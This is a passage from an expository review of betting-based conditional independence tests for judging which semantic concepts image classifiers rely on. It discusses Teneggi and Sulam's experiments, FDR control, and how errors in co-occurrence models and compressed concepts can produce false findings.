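Teneggi and Sulam turn each test into a betting game. The bettor starts with a wealth of $K_0 = 1$ and stakes a fraction $v_t$ of it at every step:

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t \kappa_t)$$

The payoff $\kappa_t$ lies between −1 and 1, and the bettor must fix the stake before seeing it. It compares something real with something resampled:

$$\kappa_t = \tanh\big(\rho_t(\text{real}) - \rho_t(\text{resampled})\big)$$

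The function $\rho_t$ gives high values to data that look real and low values to data that look resampled, judging only by earlier steps.

Each step of the global conditional test uses a new picture. The program records the network's output and the concept amounts, then draws a second amount of grass from the distribution of grass given the other concepts. The bettor wins if the real amount of grass fits the recorded output better than the resampled amount does. Only the local test runs the network again, and there the bettor wins by telling the two groups of outputs apart. The global test doesn't need a model of the concepts, because it creates its fake data by swapping the grass amounts of two pictures.

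If the null hypothesis is true, real and resampled data are interchangeable, so wins and losses balance and the expected wealth never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the test rejects when the wealth reaches 20. If the bettor stakes half the wealth and the payoff is 0.4 each time, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. It is 18.5 after 16 steps and 22.2 after 17, so the test rejects at step 17.

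The limit holds over the entire game, so an analyst can check the wealth after every picture and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Checking an ordinary p-value after every picture would produce extra false positives.

Teneggi and Sulam control the FDR across $m$ concepts by requiring a wealth of $m/\alpha$ for the first rejection, $m/(2\alpha)$ for the second, and so on. For 20 concepts and $\alpha = 0.05$, these thresholds are 400, 200 and eventually 20. If wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, it takes 33 steps to reach 400. The guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another, which suits overlapping concepts. The step-by-step rule is stricter than the theorem behind it requires. If all 20 concepts ended with a wealth of 100, the theorem would allow the analyst to reject all 20 null hypotheses, but the rule would reject none.

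The time to rejection also ranks the concepts. If the test rejects for cow after 10 pictures and for grass after 30, cow ranks higher. Teneggi and Sulam prefer this to ranking by p-value, since a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. However, rejection time doesn't directly measure effect size either, because a small effect can be easy to detect when there is little noise. Teneggi and Sulam say that guarantees for the rejection times of their tests remain an open problem.

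### Counting digits, animals and birds

Teneggi and Sulam repeated each test 100 times on synthetic data with known distributions. All three tests rejected true null hypotheses at most 5% of the time, and they rejected false ones sooner when the dependence was stronger. The choice of $\rho_t$ also mattered, because the conditional test never detected an effect, however strong, when $\rho_t$ was based on a linear function.

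They next trained a ResNet-18 to count coloured digits in a grid, with over 99% accuracy. They designed the pictures so that the number of red threes depended on the numbers of orange threes and green fives, and the number of green fives depended on the number of blue zeros. Like grass, blue zeros were therefore correlated with red threes but added no information once the number of green fives was known. The conditional test handled blue zeros correctly. With only 100 pictures, it ranked the irrelevant blue twos above green fives, but this error disappeared with more data.

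The local test found that green fives mattered to the predicted number of red threes when the picture contained orange threes. Grad-CAM highlighted only the red threes, which Teneggi and Sulam treat as a weakness of heatmaps. But Grad-CAM may have been right about what the network used, because a network can count red threes by looking at them alone. The researchers built the pictures so that the number of red threes varies with the number of green fives, so the output changes with the fives even if the network ignores them. The test did not hold the actual number of red threes fixed, which has the same effect as leaving "cow" off the list when testing grass.

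The photograph experiments used eight networks that relate pictures to text. For ten animal species, the researchers tested 20 attributes each, ten common in the species and ten absent from it. They compared their tests with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), a linear classifier trained on the concept amounts. Rank agreement measures how similar the networks' rankings are, on a scale from −1 to 1. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart.

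| Method | Common attributes among the top ten, animals | Rank agreement, animals | Rank agreement, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global test | 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Global conditional test | 5.7 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| PCBM | 5.3 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

A random order would put five common attributes in the top ten, so the conditional test did little better than chance by this measure. The measure is crude, since a network needn't use every common attribute and can use one that giraffes lack, such as "flippers", as evidence against that class. The appendix also gives dalmatians the same attributes as elephants, including tusks. This may be just an error in the table, but if the experiment used that list, one class in ten had the wrong attributes. The advantage over PCBM on Imagenette is small, given that the standard deviations of the agreement scores are around 0.2.

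The local test looks far better on 100 photographs of birds, but its high score there is little evidence that the network relied on the selected attributes. The researchers tested 14 attributes per picture, seven present and seven absent, and the selected attributes matched the annotations with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. They had chosen present attributes that were much more common in the bird's own species than in others. Conditioning on such an attribute draws more pictures of that species, which raises the species' output whichever features the network uses, so a high score is expected.

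On Imagenette, the local test found that "fishing" mattered for a picture of a dog in water, even though it was among the least important concepts for English springers in the global PCBM ranking.

### Errors in the model of co-occurrence

Suppose the analyst testing the network that ignores grass believes that grass appears in 70% of pictures with a cow and 30% of the others, when the true figures are 80% and 20%. The resampled labels then give an average difference of 32 points, with a standard deviation of about 3. The real difference is still 48, more than five standard deviations away, so the test wrongly finds grass significant, with a tiny p-value. Drawing more resampled labels doesn't help, and adding pictures makes the false result look more certain. In the betting version, the bettor learns to recognise the faulty labels, so its wealth grows even though the network ignores grass.

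Teneggi and Sulam estimate the distribution from other pictures. To resample grass for one picture, their program picks another picture with similar amounts of the remaining concepts, copies its amount of grass and adds some noise. They define "similar" so that about 2,000 pictures effectively contribute. The Imagenette training set has 9,469 pictures, or about 950 per class, so the resampled values for a picture of a church must come partly from other classes. Teneggi and Sulam acknowledge that as the effective number of contributing pictures grows, the method ends up sampling from all pictures equally and ignoring the other concepts. Some concepts may therefore have passed the conditional test only because the sampler didn't match the other concepts closely enough. Their checks of the false positive rate don't show whether this happened, because those checks used the exact distributions.

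Reyero-Lobo and colleagues calculate how much damage a faulty model can do in a related betting test. Their test trains a second model to predict the output from the concepts and compares its errors with real and resampled values. Earlier bounds depended only on the distance between the estimated and true distributions, so they had to cover the worst possible statistic. The new bound also uses the second model. With a stake of $\lambda$, and leaving aside a small probability that its conditions fail, the false positive rate over $N$ steps is at most

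$$\alpha \exp\left(\lambda \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n b_n\right).$$

Here $a_n$ is the error in the model of co-occurrence at step $n$, and $b_n$ measures how much the second model still depends on a concept it should ignore. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a stake of 0.5, 200 steps and $a_n = b_n = 0.1$, the bound is 13.6%. If $b_n$ falls to 0.01, the bound drops to 5.5%, because badly resampled grass, for example, has little effect on a second model that has learned to ignore grass.

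They tried their tests on HIV mutations and drug resistance, and none of the tests rejected the null hypothesis for a mutation considered unimportant. The bound doesn't apply to Teneggi and Sulam's payoff or to knockoffs, but an analyst could use the same type of test for concepts.

Even an accurate model of co-occurrence can't correct for poor measurement of the other concepts. Suppose the "cow" concept is wrong for 10% of pictures. Among the pictures it marks as containing a cow, the network from the first example predicts "cow" for 88% of those with grass and 65% of those without, because grass helps identify which marks are wrong. Grass now adds information about the output, so the null hypothesis is false and a correct test will reject it, even though the network ignores grass. A list of 20 concept amounts is a very compressed version of a picture, and *Embedding-Bias in Conditional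 Independence Testing* describes how replacing the conditioning variables with a compressed version can destroy conditional independence.

### Requirements for patch concepts

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Teneggi and Sulam tested concepts made from patches. Their methods both need one number per concept for each picture. CRAFT could supply this by computing its concept amounts for the whole picture. ACE only groups segments, so an analyst would first have to define an amount, such as the similarity between a cluster's centre and the closest segment in the picture.

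As with CAVs, the test needs pictures that were not used to extract the concepts. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (2026) applies the same principle to text by using representations trained on a separate collection. ACE's 50 pictures per class would be far too few. Teneggi and Sulam allowed up to 800 for the conditional test, in addition to the pictures used for their sampler.

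Modelling how patch concepts occur together is the hardest requirement. Methods such as NMF produce non-negative amounts with many exact zeros. These amounts don't follow a normal distribution, so knockoffs that match only their means and correlations would be easy to tell from the originals. *DiffKnock* (2025) generates knockoffs with a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce samples like its training data. This could capture such distributions better, but it would need many training images. *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025) offers another way to compare real and resampled values, but its proof that the test detects real effects assumes a known conditional distribution.

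Even with a perfect model, a conditional test can miss important concepts that are near-duplicates. If the amounts of ACE's three ocean clusters rise and fall together, each adds almost nothing once the other two are known, so the test might find none of them significant even for a network that depends heavily on water. The analyst could merge such clusters first, as ABC does, or test them as a group. However, merging makes knockoffs harder to use, because at a target of 0.1 they select either ten or more concepts or none, and ABC ends with only 4 to 12 per class. The betting test has no such minimum, so it can select a single strong concept.

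To test whether the network relies on a patch, not just whether the patch predicts its output, the analyst has to change the patch and run the network again. XRT provides a test for this. For a picture of a cow on grass, a generative model would produce many versions that replace the grass with other plausible ground and leave the cow's pixels unchanged. If the network ignores grass, its outputs should stay the same, even when the analyst's list of concepts omits "cow". Unrealistic repainting could itself change the outputs, so the analyst would also need to repaint the grass with different grass as a control.
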